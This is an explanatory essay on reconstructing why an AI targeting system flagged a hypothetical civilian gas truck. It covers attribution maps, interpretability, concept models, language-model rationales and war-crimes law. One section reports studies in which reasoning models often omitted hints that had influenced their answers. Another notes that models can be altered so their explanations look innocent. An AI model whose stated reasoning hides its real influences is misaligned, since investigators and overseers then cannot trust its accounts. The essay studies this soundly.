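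A theorem about the worst case doesn't show how often trained networks behave like A and B. The paper also reports that, for a very simple family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution was wrong between a quarter and half of the time. Experiments on three image collections, with ten networks for each, tested whether attributions could be used to predict if brightening a single pixel would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. So did gradient maps, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. Single pixels are a harsh test, and nobody would ask about one after a strike, but the theorem extends to groups of features such as a whole road.

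The theorem does not cover the case where investigators use the same truck on asphalt as the reference and ask what happens when asphalt replaces the dirt road, because the reference then falls within the range of the question. Completeness guarantees that the attributions for the road's pixels add up to exactly 0.91 − 0.74 = 0.17. But investigators can get that number from the two scores alone, and the map only divides it among the pixels.

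### What repeated queries can settle

Bilodeau and colleagues also show what does work, which is to run the model many times. Suppose investigators want to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and they know that the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature. They try n random values within the range and look for any change in the output. This test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

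1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a probability of 92 per cent. By the paper's estimate, ten pixels that may all vary at once need roughly 20,000 runs for 90 per cent, which takes nearly five minutes at the faster D-RISE speed. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. On the same pattern, 20 pixels would need about 210 million runs, which would take more than a month. The truck alone covers 2,000 pixels. Investigators also rarely know L for a large network. If the best limit they can prove is 100 instead of 1, even a single feature needs about 575 runs.

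A narrower question avoids this explosion. "Can any change to the road affect the score?" can't practically be answered by trial, but "Would the system have raised the alert if this road had been asphalt?" takes one run for each version of the asphalt. Counterfactual tests answer the second kind of question by running the system, so they don't depend on attributions.

### When does an explanation carry information?

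Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask a broader question: how much does an explanation of one decision reveal about the model? They start with the set of all functions that the model could be, given what people already know about it. From these they keep the ones that give the same output for the picture, a set they call F_predict. The smaller set F_explain contains only those that also receive the same explanation. An explanation is informative if

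R(F_explain) < R(F_predict)

R stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random coin tosses. To estimate it, one tosses a coin for each of n random pictures, finds the function in the set that best matches the tosses, and averages the quality of the match over many rounds. If the explanation leaves this average unchanged, the functions consistent with it are as flexible as the original set. For example, "The score was 0.91 because the network computed 0.91" is perfectly faithful but rules out no functions.

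Common explanations fail this test when the model could be any of a very rich set of functions. For gradients, this is because someone can bend any differentiable function in a tiny region around the input until it has the required gradient, without changing it elsewhere. The gradient therefore puts no useful limit on the model's behaviour even a short distance from the input. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and a counterfactual explanation is uninformative for rich sets of functions if it gives only one input that the model would put in another class.

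The result for counterfactuals doesn't invalidate the tests on the truck, because the definition measures what an explanation reveals about other inputs, while the score of 0.74 on asphalt is only needed to determine whether this alert depended on the road. To the objection that local explanations are only meant to cover one decision, Günther and colleagues reply that a method can hardly be judged on isolated decisions, and that every practical method examines the function at other points anyway. This is a good reason to demand more from explanation methods in general. In a strike inquiry, the theorem matters most when a developer offers an explanation of one false alert as reassurance about future ones.

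These explanations become informative under stricter conditions. Gradients become informative if the model has a limit on its gradient and on how fast the gradient can change. They also become informative for a wider set of models if the explanation is guaranteed to vary only slowly within a stated distance of the picture. A counterfactual becomes informative if it comes with proof that no closer input changes the class, because it then describes a whole region. The paper notes that accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist, but leaves open how low the curvature must be for an explanation to be useful in practice. Its theorems apply to inputs of any kind, but it doesn't study what they mean for images in particular.

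Guaranteeing that an explanation holds for every input in a region takes a lot of computation. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes one such guarantee, in which a set of features is provably sufficient if, while those features stay fixed, no change to the others within a stated distance can change the result. Software called a verifier can check this. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, 2026) describes finding provable explanations as computationally intractable for neural networks in general. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) adds that, for a single decision, no efficient method can guarantee an explanation within a fixed factor of the smallest possible size. Measuring stability takes less computation, but the result can mislead. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, attention rollout was very stable on one vision transformer, but its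 maps barely distinguished one part of the picture from another, so little in them could change when the picture did.

### Two maps of one picture

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists reported that explanation methods had given them conflicting accounts of the same prediction. The paper also measured how far the methods disagreed on photographs classified by a ResNet-18 network. The pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated (0.001), while LIME and Kernel SHAP, which ranked larger regions, had a correlation of about 0.90.

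The low figure probably exaggerates the conflict. Most pixels matter little, so their order is close to arbitrary, and two maps can highlight the same truck while ranking thousands of background pixels differently. The high figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because LIME and Kernel SHAP are similar methods. Both used the same ready-made regions and fit a sum of regional effects to the scores of partly hidden pictures, so if hiding a region misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the other.

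Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they settle disagreements between explanation methods. In 86 per cent of the answers, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which explanation is correct, because the methods compute different quantities. A court would therefore first have to decide what it wants to know.

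Explanations can also differ because they describe different networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if features are correlated, no ranking that puts every pair of them in order can be both faithful and stable. Suppose cylindrical loads and dirt roads usually occur together in the training pictures. Two training runs could produce equally accurate networks, one of which relies more on the load and the other more on the road. A ranking that put the load and the road in the same order for both networks would be wrong about one of them. Investigators only need a ranking for the network that scored the truck, but they have to examine that network itself, not a retrained substitute with the same accuracy.

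### When the parties want different answers

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. By that distinction, an army's engineers are in a cooperative setting because they want to find the fault, while its lawyers, who may want an account that nobody can challenge, are in an adversarial one. The paper's usual example of an adversarial setting is a bank that has to explain a refused loan to an applicant who might contest it. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data, and each choice can change the explanation. In a small constructed example, comparing a person with everyone instead of with members of their own group moved nearly all the attribution from one feature to another.

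An explanation can be selective without containing a lie, as the choice of the empty road as a reference input showed. Counterfactual tests also leave room for selection. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant in a set of credit records. An army could report that the truck's score fell to 0.22 without the cylinders and omit that it also fell below the threshold on asphalt. Developers can also alter a model so that its explanations look innocent, as studies cited by Günther and colleagues show.

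Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner has to be able to query the model to check an explanation, and that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanation and test the model directly. This is convincing for explanations that the army supplies. Investigators may still find their own maps useful for deciding which edits to try, and Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, provided the examiner designs and runs them. If the army runs the queries unobserved and passes on only the answers, investigators also need evidence that the answers come from the right model. A replay that matches the logged scores and a hash deposited before the strike would supply much of that evidence.

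Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output. The example of the tube and the clutter showed that they are right if a reason means each feature's share of the score. But once somebody specifies how to edit the picture, there is a definite answer to whether the alert would have appeared without the cylinders, or on asphalt, though the choice of edit is open to dispute. Bordt and colleagues ran their experiments on tables of data about people. Pictures probably give an interested party even more room to choose aSuitable explanation, because there are so many ways to divide a picture into features and fill in what is removed.

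### Must a faithful explanation be the model itself?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a more general objection in 2019. She argued that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes "would equal the original model", so nobody would need the original. This is true of an explanation that has to reproduce the model's output for every input, but not of a limited statement about one decision. "On this asphalt, the truck would have scored 0.74" can be entirely true without giving the network's output for millions of other inputs. A milder objection is harder to answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues, about language models, that methods applied after training can succeed but that ordinary training does nothing to guarantee it.

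*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues, against Rudin and other critics, that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. It cites a study in which radiologists working with AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw attribution maps. That benefit doesn't carry over to a strike inquiry. The radiologists used the maps before deciding, and researchers could count their correct answers over many cases. An inquiry examines a single past decision, and better average performance is no evidence that a particular map is right.

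They also argue that explanations can help users predict how a model's output will change when its input changes. This applies to investigators too, except that they can use a map to predict that the score will fall without the cylinders and then test the prediction, while a doctor with a patient waiting may have to act on a prediction without checking it.

Another part of the defence is that explanations can give doctors evidence to justify their decisions. For a strike, that depends on whether the operator saw the explanation before acting. A map shown beside the 0.91 was part of the operator's grounds for acting, even if it was misleading, and an inquiry should ask whether it was reasonable to rely on it. A map computed six months later may help to show what the network did, but it can't make the operator's decision any better justified than it was on the day.

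Hatherley and colleagues also ask why critics hold software to a higher standard than human experts, whose explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgements. An inquiry has a practical reason to do so, because investigators can change one detail in a stored frame and run it through the archived network again. They could not put the crew of the Vincennes back in front of the same screens with one detail changed. Where such a test is possible, a merely plausible explanation is a poor substitute for it.

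In their example, a manager cites a lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money won't change the decision. Likewise, an army that blamed a false alert on the cylinders alone could add thousands of pictures of gas trucks to the training data and still get false alerts on dirt roads.

The part of the defence that best fits a strike inquiry concerns what other writers call institutional explanations. These describe how the developers designed the system and what they did to avoid bias. Hatherley and colleagues would add its reliability, training data and known failure cases. For the truck, such explanations could include the number of civilian trucks in the training pictures and any earlier false alerts on cylindrical loads. The army may still select which of these records it hands over,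 but most date from before the strike, when nobody knew which answer would be convenient.

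## Is it better to open the network, design it to be readable, or ask it?

An attribution map that highlights the invented truck's gas cylinders doesn't show what the network detected there. It may have detected tubes, bare metal or a repeating pattern that also occurs on military vehicles, and each possibility puts different trucks at risk. Some researchers look for the answer inside the network, and others build networks whose intermediate steps have names. Some targeting systems now also include a language model that can write out reasons.

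### Features and circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron. A neuron is one of the network's simple units. The paper defines a feature as a direction in a layer, which is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons and often just one neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

One neuron in a middle layer detects cars. Its weights are positive for car windows in the upper part of the area it covers and for wheels in the lower part, which people can read as the rule "windows above wheels". A launcher detector might similarly have positive weights for tubes above wheels, and an investigator could check whether a road feature also fed into it. Such readings can be tested by changing the weights, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect. Researchers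 studying neurons that detect curves set all the weights by hand according to their theory, and the result behaved much like the original.

However, the next layer has no neuron that responds only to cars. The network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. After thousands of hours, the researchers wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of one model.

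### Switching a feature off

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate these mixed features. For each patch of a picture, it rewrites a layer's output x as a sum of learned directions d:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where zₖ = max(0, wₖ·(x − b) + βₖ)

Training penalises both the error of the sum and the total size of the z values, so most z values are zero for any one patch. Each direction counts as a feature, and its z measures how strongly that feature is present. People usually name a feature by looking at the patches where its z is highest.

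Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a classifier that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. The classifier's last stage divided each picture into a 7 by 7 grid, and the autoencoder had 8,192 features. Some features corresponded roughly to landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. Sharma chose eight of these and, on the pictures where each feature was strongest, compared the effect of blurring the matching part of the picture with the effect of setting the feature to zero inside the network.

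| Intervention | Average drop in the correct class's raw number | Predictions that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature switched off in one cell | 0.007 | 0 |
| Feature switched off in all 49 cells | 0.098 | 0 |
| Matching cell blurred | 0.478 | 1.5 |
| Matching cell and its neighbours blurred | 4.503 | 22.0 |
| Random area of the same kind blurred | 1.074 | 4.5 |

The features led to parts of the picture that mattered, but no single feature was decisive. Sharma suggests that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features, which is plausible, but he or she didn't try switching off several related features together. The blurred area also covers up to 9 of the 49 cells, so it hides much more than one aircraft part. This is a single-author preprint about eight hand-picked features. Still, it shows why an investigator who found an active "tube" feature in the truck's frame would not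 yet have found the cause of the alert. They would have to switch the feature off and see whether the score fell below 0.80.

Naming the feature is also harder than it looks, because every patch in a vision transformer receives information from the rest of the picture. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that the patch where a feature is active is often not what activates it. One feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose. A feature active on the truck's cylinders could similarly depend on the road.

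There is also no agreed measure of whether a feature means anything to people. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had one language model describe a feature from captioned pictures and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active. They checked the resulting score in a user study. The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality did not correlate with this score or with one another.

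### Would two experts find the same features?

An autoencoder starts from random numbers, so two experts who each train one on the same network will get different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how much this matters for two vision networks. Li paired each feature from one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another, switched off each in turn, and compared the changes in the network's output, δ and δ′:

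error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² ÷ Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. An army's expert and the victims' expert could each switch off the "tube" feature and honestly report different results.

No pair passed when the second autoencoder's directions stayed random, so training does find something real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. In its tests on language models, autoencoders with parts frozen at random values came within 3 to 8 per cent of fully trained ones at picking out information with five features. Li's test seems more relevant to an investigation because it measures a feature's effect on the output.

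### How much do these accounts cover?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of three networks and linked their features into a circuit for each picture. It scores a circuit C against the full model G and an empty circuit:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(empty)] ÷ [m(G) − m(empty)]

Here m is the raw number for the class, compared with the average over all classes. Over 1,500 photographs and a range of circuit sizes, the circuits averaged 94 per cent for one network and 85 and 82 per cent for the others, while random circuits got 27 to 30 per cent. But when the researchers switched off a circuit's features in one layer, the activity of its later features fell by only about 54 per cent on average (31 to 36 per cent for random circuits). The circuits therefore reproduce most of the output, but the links between their features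 explain only about half of the later features' activity.

The same paper comes closest to explaining a single classification. For one photograph of a freight car, the circuit showed that the "freight car" feature drew on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is a shortcut, because many freight cars in the training pictures are covered in it. The researchers used one picture from each of seven classes to find shortcut features, then switched those features off. The networks became better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures that contained only the shortcut. Their score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

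That is roughly what an investigator would want for the dirt road. However, nobody was disputing those classifications, and earlier work had already reported a shortcut in each of the seven classes, so the researchers knew what to look for and chose pictures that contained it.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for the connections a vision transformer needs to recognise a class. They ran the transformer on pairs of pictures, one with the object and one in which software had removed the object and filled the gap. One connection at a time, they replaced the signal from the first picture with the signal from the second, and dropped the connection if this made little difference. In one network, fewer than 10 per cent of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the class.

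They also used circuits to correct a model. Writing a misleading word on a picture can make some models name the word instead of the object. When they suppressed the circuit responsible, the success rate of attacks with large text fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent.

For the truck, this method would miss the road's influence, just as using the empty road as a reference input would, because it drops connections that carry information about the road. Żukowska and colleagues intended this, because they wanted circuits for objects. Investigators could instead use pairs in which only the road changes. They would still have to expect more than one possible circuit, since circuits for the same class from different samples of pictures shared only about 60 to 80 per cent of their combined connections. Żukowska and colleagues suggest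 that the network has several overlapping ways of doing the same thing.

These percentages don't measure how much of a network people can put into words. In one of Li's settings, 552 features were active on an average patch, and the autoencoder still missed about a tenth of the layer's variation. An accurate account of one decision could therefore be far too long for a court to follow. Developers can reduce the number of connections that need explaining by training a network with most of its weights at zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) did this with language models, but it acknowledges that its circuits are not fully faithful either.

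### A network that has to name what it sees

A concept bottleneck model has named intermediate steps. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it, the first part, g, scores a list of concepts that people have chosen and labelled, and the second part, f, computes the class from those scores alone:

concepts = g(picture), class = f(concepts)

Suppose the army had built the truck's classifier this way, with three concepts and a weighted sum.

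| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch tubes | 0.95 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Raised launch frame | 0.70 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Gas valves | 0.12 | −5 | −0.6 |
| Constant | | | −3.0 |
| Total | | | 2.3 |

The final score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2.3), or 0.91. Anyone can see that the system mistook the cylinders for launch tubes and the rack for a launch frame. An operator who knew that the truck carried gas could have set "gas valves" to 1, and the score would have dropped to 0.11. If the system logged the concept scores, investigators would have all this without computing any maps.

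They would not know why "launch tubes" scored 0.95, since g is still an ordinary black-box network. A more serious problem is leakage, which means that a concept's score may contain information about something other than that concept. Suppose investigators replace the dirt road with asphalt and the score for "launch tubes" falls from 0.95 to 0.64, although the cylinders haven't changed. The final score falls to 0.74, below the threshold. Raising the "tubes" score on dirt roads helped the network recognise launchers during training, so that score now partly reflects the road surface. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), a leaking concept's score can no longer be read as the probability that the concept is present.

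*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurately predicted concepts can leak, so testing their accuracy won't necessarily reveal the problem. Its test trains one simple classifier on the true values of the concepts least related to the class and another on the model's predicted values for those concepts. If the predicted values work better, they carry extra information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler test, checking whether a model is more accurate than its concepts should allow. If a launcher and a gas truck have identical true values for every concept on the list, no rule based on those values can tell them apart, so a model that can must be using something else.

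*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy in which developers force each concept to be either 0 or 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the truck counts as having tubes and a frame but no valves on either surface, so the road no longer affects the result in this case. But the total is now 4, which gives a score of 0.98, so rounding has also removed the little uncertainty there was in the score.

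Some models also have bypasses that let f use information from outside the concepts, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on how much more each concept's score revealed about the class than its true value did. The basic model scored 0.052, two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108, and a fourth, called ECBM, scored only 0.002. ECBM's result looks excellent until one learns that it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. An army could show an inquiry a list of concepts with almost no leakage that had played no part in the decision. (The comparison used one training run per design.)

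The loss of accuracy depends largely on the list of concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) reported about 76 per cent accuracy on 200 bird species when they trained the two parts separately and 80 per cent when they trained them together, against about 82 per cent for an ordinary network. Those figures are six years old and come from a task with many carefully labelled concepts. Concept embedding models, which give each concept a list of numbers instead of one score, aim to reduce the loss. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that they tend to leak more, so developers may be regaining accuracy by giving up some of the readability they wanted.

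### A network that compares with examples

Prototype networks such as ProtoPNet need no list of concepts. They store patches from training pictures, measure how closely parts of a new picture resemble them, and add up the weighted similarities. For the truck, a stored patch of launch tubes might have a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 4, and a patch of dirt track a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 1.4:

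4 × 0.9 + 1.4 × 0.9 − 2.55 = 2.31, which gives a score of 0.91

This design could expose an unsuspected shortcut, because an engineer looking through the stored patches would come across a picture of a road. Setting the road's similarity to zero gives 0.74, and setting the tubes' similarity to zero gives 0.22.

The weakness is that the network measures similarity between lists of numbers in its interior, where two patches may be close for reasons no one can see in the pictures. The patch labelled as tubes could match partly because of the dust around it, in which case the tubes' share of the sum would include some of the road's effect. People also tend to find such comparisons convincing. In the *HIVE* study, which included ProtoPNet, explanations raised people's trust even in wrong predictions.

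Neither design can be added in time to explain a strike that has already happened. An army that wants to build them into its next system would do well to run counterfactual tests on the concepts and prototypes before anyone assumes their names are accurate.

### A written rationale

A language model can produce an explanation that anyone can read, and this requires no special design or access to the model's weights. Military Times reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude model, within Maven, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The article gives no source for this and doesn't describe what information the model receives.

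Suppose a similar system handles the truck. The image network passes on a label, a score and a position, and the language model writes, "Vehicle carries six launch tubes on a known rocket route. No civilians observed." The language model never had access to the image network's weights or inner layers. It could write about tubes because rocket launchers generally have them, and it would have written much the same if the 0.91 score had come entirely from the road. A reader therefore can't tell from the text what caused the score.

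Giving a language model access to a network's internal activity helps only partly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes "oracles", language models trained to answer questions about another network's internal activity. An oracle may still give a plausible but wrong explanation that draws on its own skill with language.

The text is, however, good evidence of the information the system gave the operator. If it was on the screen before the approval, investigators can compare each claim with the video and ask whether the operator had reason to believe it. They may find that anyone might have made the mistake about the tubes from that height, but that "no civilians observed" meant only that nobody had looked. A rationale requested after the strike is not evidence of the operator's grounds for approving it, and neither is an attribution map computed afterwards.

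If the software drafts a legal justification for every target, having one also does very little to show that a strike was lawful. The justification's content can help show this, but only if somebody checked it.

### Do reasoning models mention what influenced them?

When one language model both ranks the targets and writes the reasons, its text could in principle describe what led to the ranking. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning is accurate by planting a cause and checking whether the text mentions it, much as others test attribution maps with watermarks.

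*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested two models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably influenced it. The researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint in those cases. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

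*Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models in March 2026 and found much higher rates of acknowledgement. The models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 influenced answers, or 69.7 per cent. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek R1 scored 39 per cent in the first test and 74.8 in the second, so much of the difference between the tests probably comes from the choice of hints and the way the answers were scored. The results therefore don't show that models became more than twice as candid within a year. *Lie to Me* used another language model to judge the answers. On the same answers, a second scoring method raised the best model's rate from 89.9 to 97.6 per cent but lowered that of OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0 to 71.9.

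Even the best of these rates would be a problem for an investigator, because if a model omits the real influence from one answer in ten, nothing in the text shows which one. A model may also mention an influence but misstate its weight. A justification that lists the truck's load, route and speed could name every influence and still not show that the route alone had put the truck at the top of the list.

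Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes moving the reasoning from the language model to a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of which facts bear on which conclusions and how strongly. Experts would first draw up the network. The language model would extract facts from documents, the network would compute the conclusion, and a language model would then put the recorded steps into words. Someone who disagreed could point to a particular step. The proposal concerns public administration and is still a concept. Leonelli describes translating free text into the network's fixed variables as the most uncertain part. In the truck example, "cylindrical load" could turn into "launch tubes" at this step.

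For a language model already in use, investigators can use the method of the hint tests. They delete the sentence about the rocket route from the stored prompt for the truck, then run the original and edited prompts 100 times each, because the answers vary. If the truck comes first in 90 runs with the sentence and in 35 without it, the sentence strongly affected the ranking, whether or not the justification mentioned it. But if the army rents the model from a company, the company may have withdrawn the version that ranked the truck by the time anyone investigates.

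## What must an investigation prove, and does it need the machine's reasons?

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. In the hypothetical attack on the gas truck, a prosecutor would ask what the operator and the commander knew, and might never need to learn why the network scored the truck at 0.91. An army would need to know why if it wanted to prevent a similar attack.

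### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 oblige states to find and prosecute people who commit the most serious violations, called grave breaches, and to suppress all other violations. States can do neither without finding out what happened, so lawyers derive a duty to investigate from these obligations. According to an analysis in Just Security, an American online forum, the law of war doesn't prescribe how to investigate. States have great discretion over how they investigate and the basis on which they decide whether anyone broke the law.

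The Geneva Academy and the ICRC published non-binding guidelines in 2019 to fill some of this gap. They call for a criminal investigation if there are grounds to suspect a war crime, and for at least an administrative one, which is less formal, into other possible violations. An effective investigation should be able to establish whether a violation occurred, identify the individual and systemic factors that contributed to it, and provide a basis for remedies. A network's reliance on dirt roads would be a systemic factor. An inquiry into the truck could therefore prove a violation without explaining the score, but it might miss a systemic factor that it should have identified.

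The European Court of Human Rights examined one such investigation in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021). In September 2009, a German colonel near Kunduz, Afghanistan, ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that Taliban fighters had hijacked. The strike killed many people, including two young sons of Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed the criminal case because the colonel had believed that only insurgents were near the tankers. He had formed that belief after his staff repeatedly asked an informant whether civilians were present. The prosecutors could check his account against recordings of the radio traffic and infrared video from the aircraft. The court ruled on the investigation, not on the strike, and found no violation.

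The investigation thus turned on one man's state of mind, and the best evidence of it was a record of what he had heard, seen and asked. For a strike with a decision-support system, the equivalent would be a record of the operator's screen and messages. (The convention that the court applies does not bind the United States, and Russia left it in 2022, so neither state would have to answer to this court for the three strikes at Zaporizhzhia, al-Qaim and Minab.)

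### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher normally meets this test, while a truck delivering gas to houses does not.

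Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attackers anticipate. The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target isn't military. Additional Protocol I of 1977 sets out all these rules. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it, but its core rules are also customary law, which binds every state.

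These rules require judging an attack from the attackers' position beforehand. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had feared a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the tribunal judged him on the situation as it appeared to him at the time. Civilian deaths alone therefore don't prove a violation. According to Just Security, an investigator has to establish whether the attackers foresaw a risk and could lawfully accept it, whether nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, or whether somebody could have foreseen and prevented it.

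### From legal elements to evidence

The table shows which of the five levels of reconstruction each legal question about the truck depends on.

| Legal question | Level | Main evidence | Need to know what caused the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the truck a military objective? | Event | Wreckage, video, witnesses | No |
| What did the commander know, and what could the commander have checked? | Input, computation and justification | Screen recordings, logged scores, messages, test reports | No |
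| Were further precautions feasible? | Justification | Time available, other sensors, staff on duty | No |
| Was the expected civilian harm excessive? | Justification | Harm estimate, video, the aim of the attack | No |
| Did somebody have the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires? | Justification | Orders, warnings received, interviews | Only if somebody may have known of the fault |
| Is the state responsible for the strike? | Event and justification | Who fired, and which rule they broke | Usually not |
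| Could anyone have foreseen this error? | Cause and justification | Counterfactual tests, earlier alerts, test design | Often |
| Will the error recur? | Cause | Counterfactual tests, training data | Yes |
| Was a developer at fault? | Cause and justification | The same, plus development records | Yes |

An investigator can assess the army's precautions without examining the inside of the network. Suppose the truck was four minutes from a town. The operator could have enlarged the picture in ten seconds or called the patrol on the next hill in two minutes, so both checks were feasible. A second drone would have taken fifteen minutes to arrive, so using it was feasible only if the army could have waited and attacked elsewhere. If the operator skipped both feasible checks and either would have revealed the gas valves, there is a strong case that the army failed to take the precautions the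 law requires. The case is equally strong whether the network based its score on the cylinders or on the road.

The network's output matters here as information that people received. To judge whether the operator had reason to rely on the 0.91, investigators need to know what the operator had been taught about false alerts, which they can learn from training materials and test reports.

### When the cause matters

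The cause of an error matters once somebody claims that the error could not have been foreseen. Suppose the developers tested the system on 1,000 civilian vehicles and it wrongly flagged 10 of them, or 1 per cent. Eight of those 10 were gas trucks, and the test included only 16 gas trucks, so the system flagged half of them. A commander who had seen only the overall rate could not have known that gas trucks were at special risk, but the developers could have found out by sorting their results by vehicle type.

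The effect of the dirt road would have been harder to discover. If every test vehicle stood on a dirt road, sorting the results would not reveal that the road raised the score. A counterfactual test after the strike shows what the developers missed. Investigators can then ask whether a competent test team would have tried other surfaces.

The finding also helps people foresee similar errors. If the army learns in March that cylindrical loads on dirt roads set off false alerts, and an operator attacks another gas truck in April, the March report is evidence that the army knew of the risk. An army that never looks for the cause can keep calling each strike an unforeseeable accident. This gives it a perverse incentive to keep its inquiries narrow, which is a good argument for the guidelines' attention to systemic factors.

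A developer's fault depends on whether a particular omission contributed to the false alert. A company that left gas trucks out of its training data may have been careless, but that carelessness did not contribute to the strike if the network would have made the same error with gas trucks in the data. To test this, experts might have to add the missing pictures and retrain the network several times, because two training runs can produce networks that rely on different features.

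Even solid proof might not lead to a remedy. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of the victims sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, ruling that such claims cannot arise from combat, so nobody had to prove in court that the equipment was defective.

### Intent, knowledge and the responsibility of states

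A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a prohibited attack. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause a result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A person who consciously takes a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and a person who should have noticed the risk but did not is negligent.

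If the operator recognised the gas truck and attacked it anyway, the case for a crime is clear. If the operator knew that half of all such alerts were false and fired without looking at the video, the operator was reckless. An operator who had never heard of the problem was negligent at most. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. However, Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites an International Criminal Court decision that requires direct intent for such war crimes. She expects AI to push the law towards standards based on knowledge and risk, since people who only supervise a system will seldom intend its errors.

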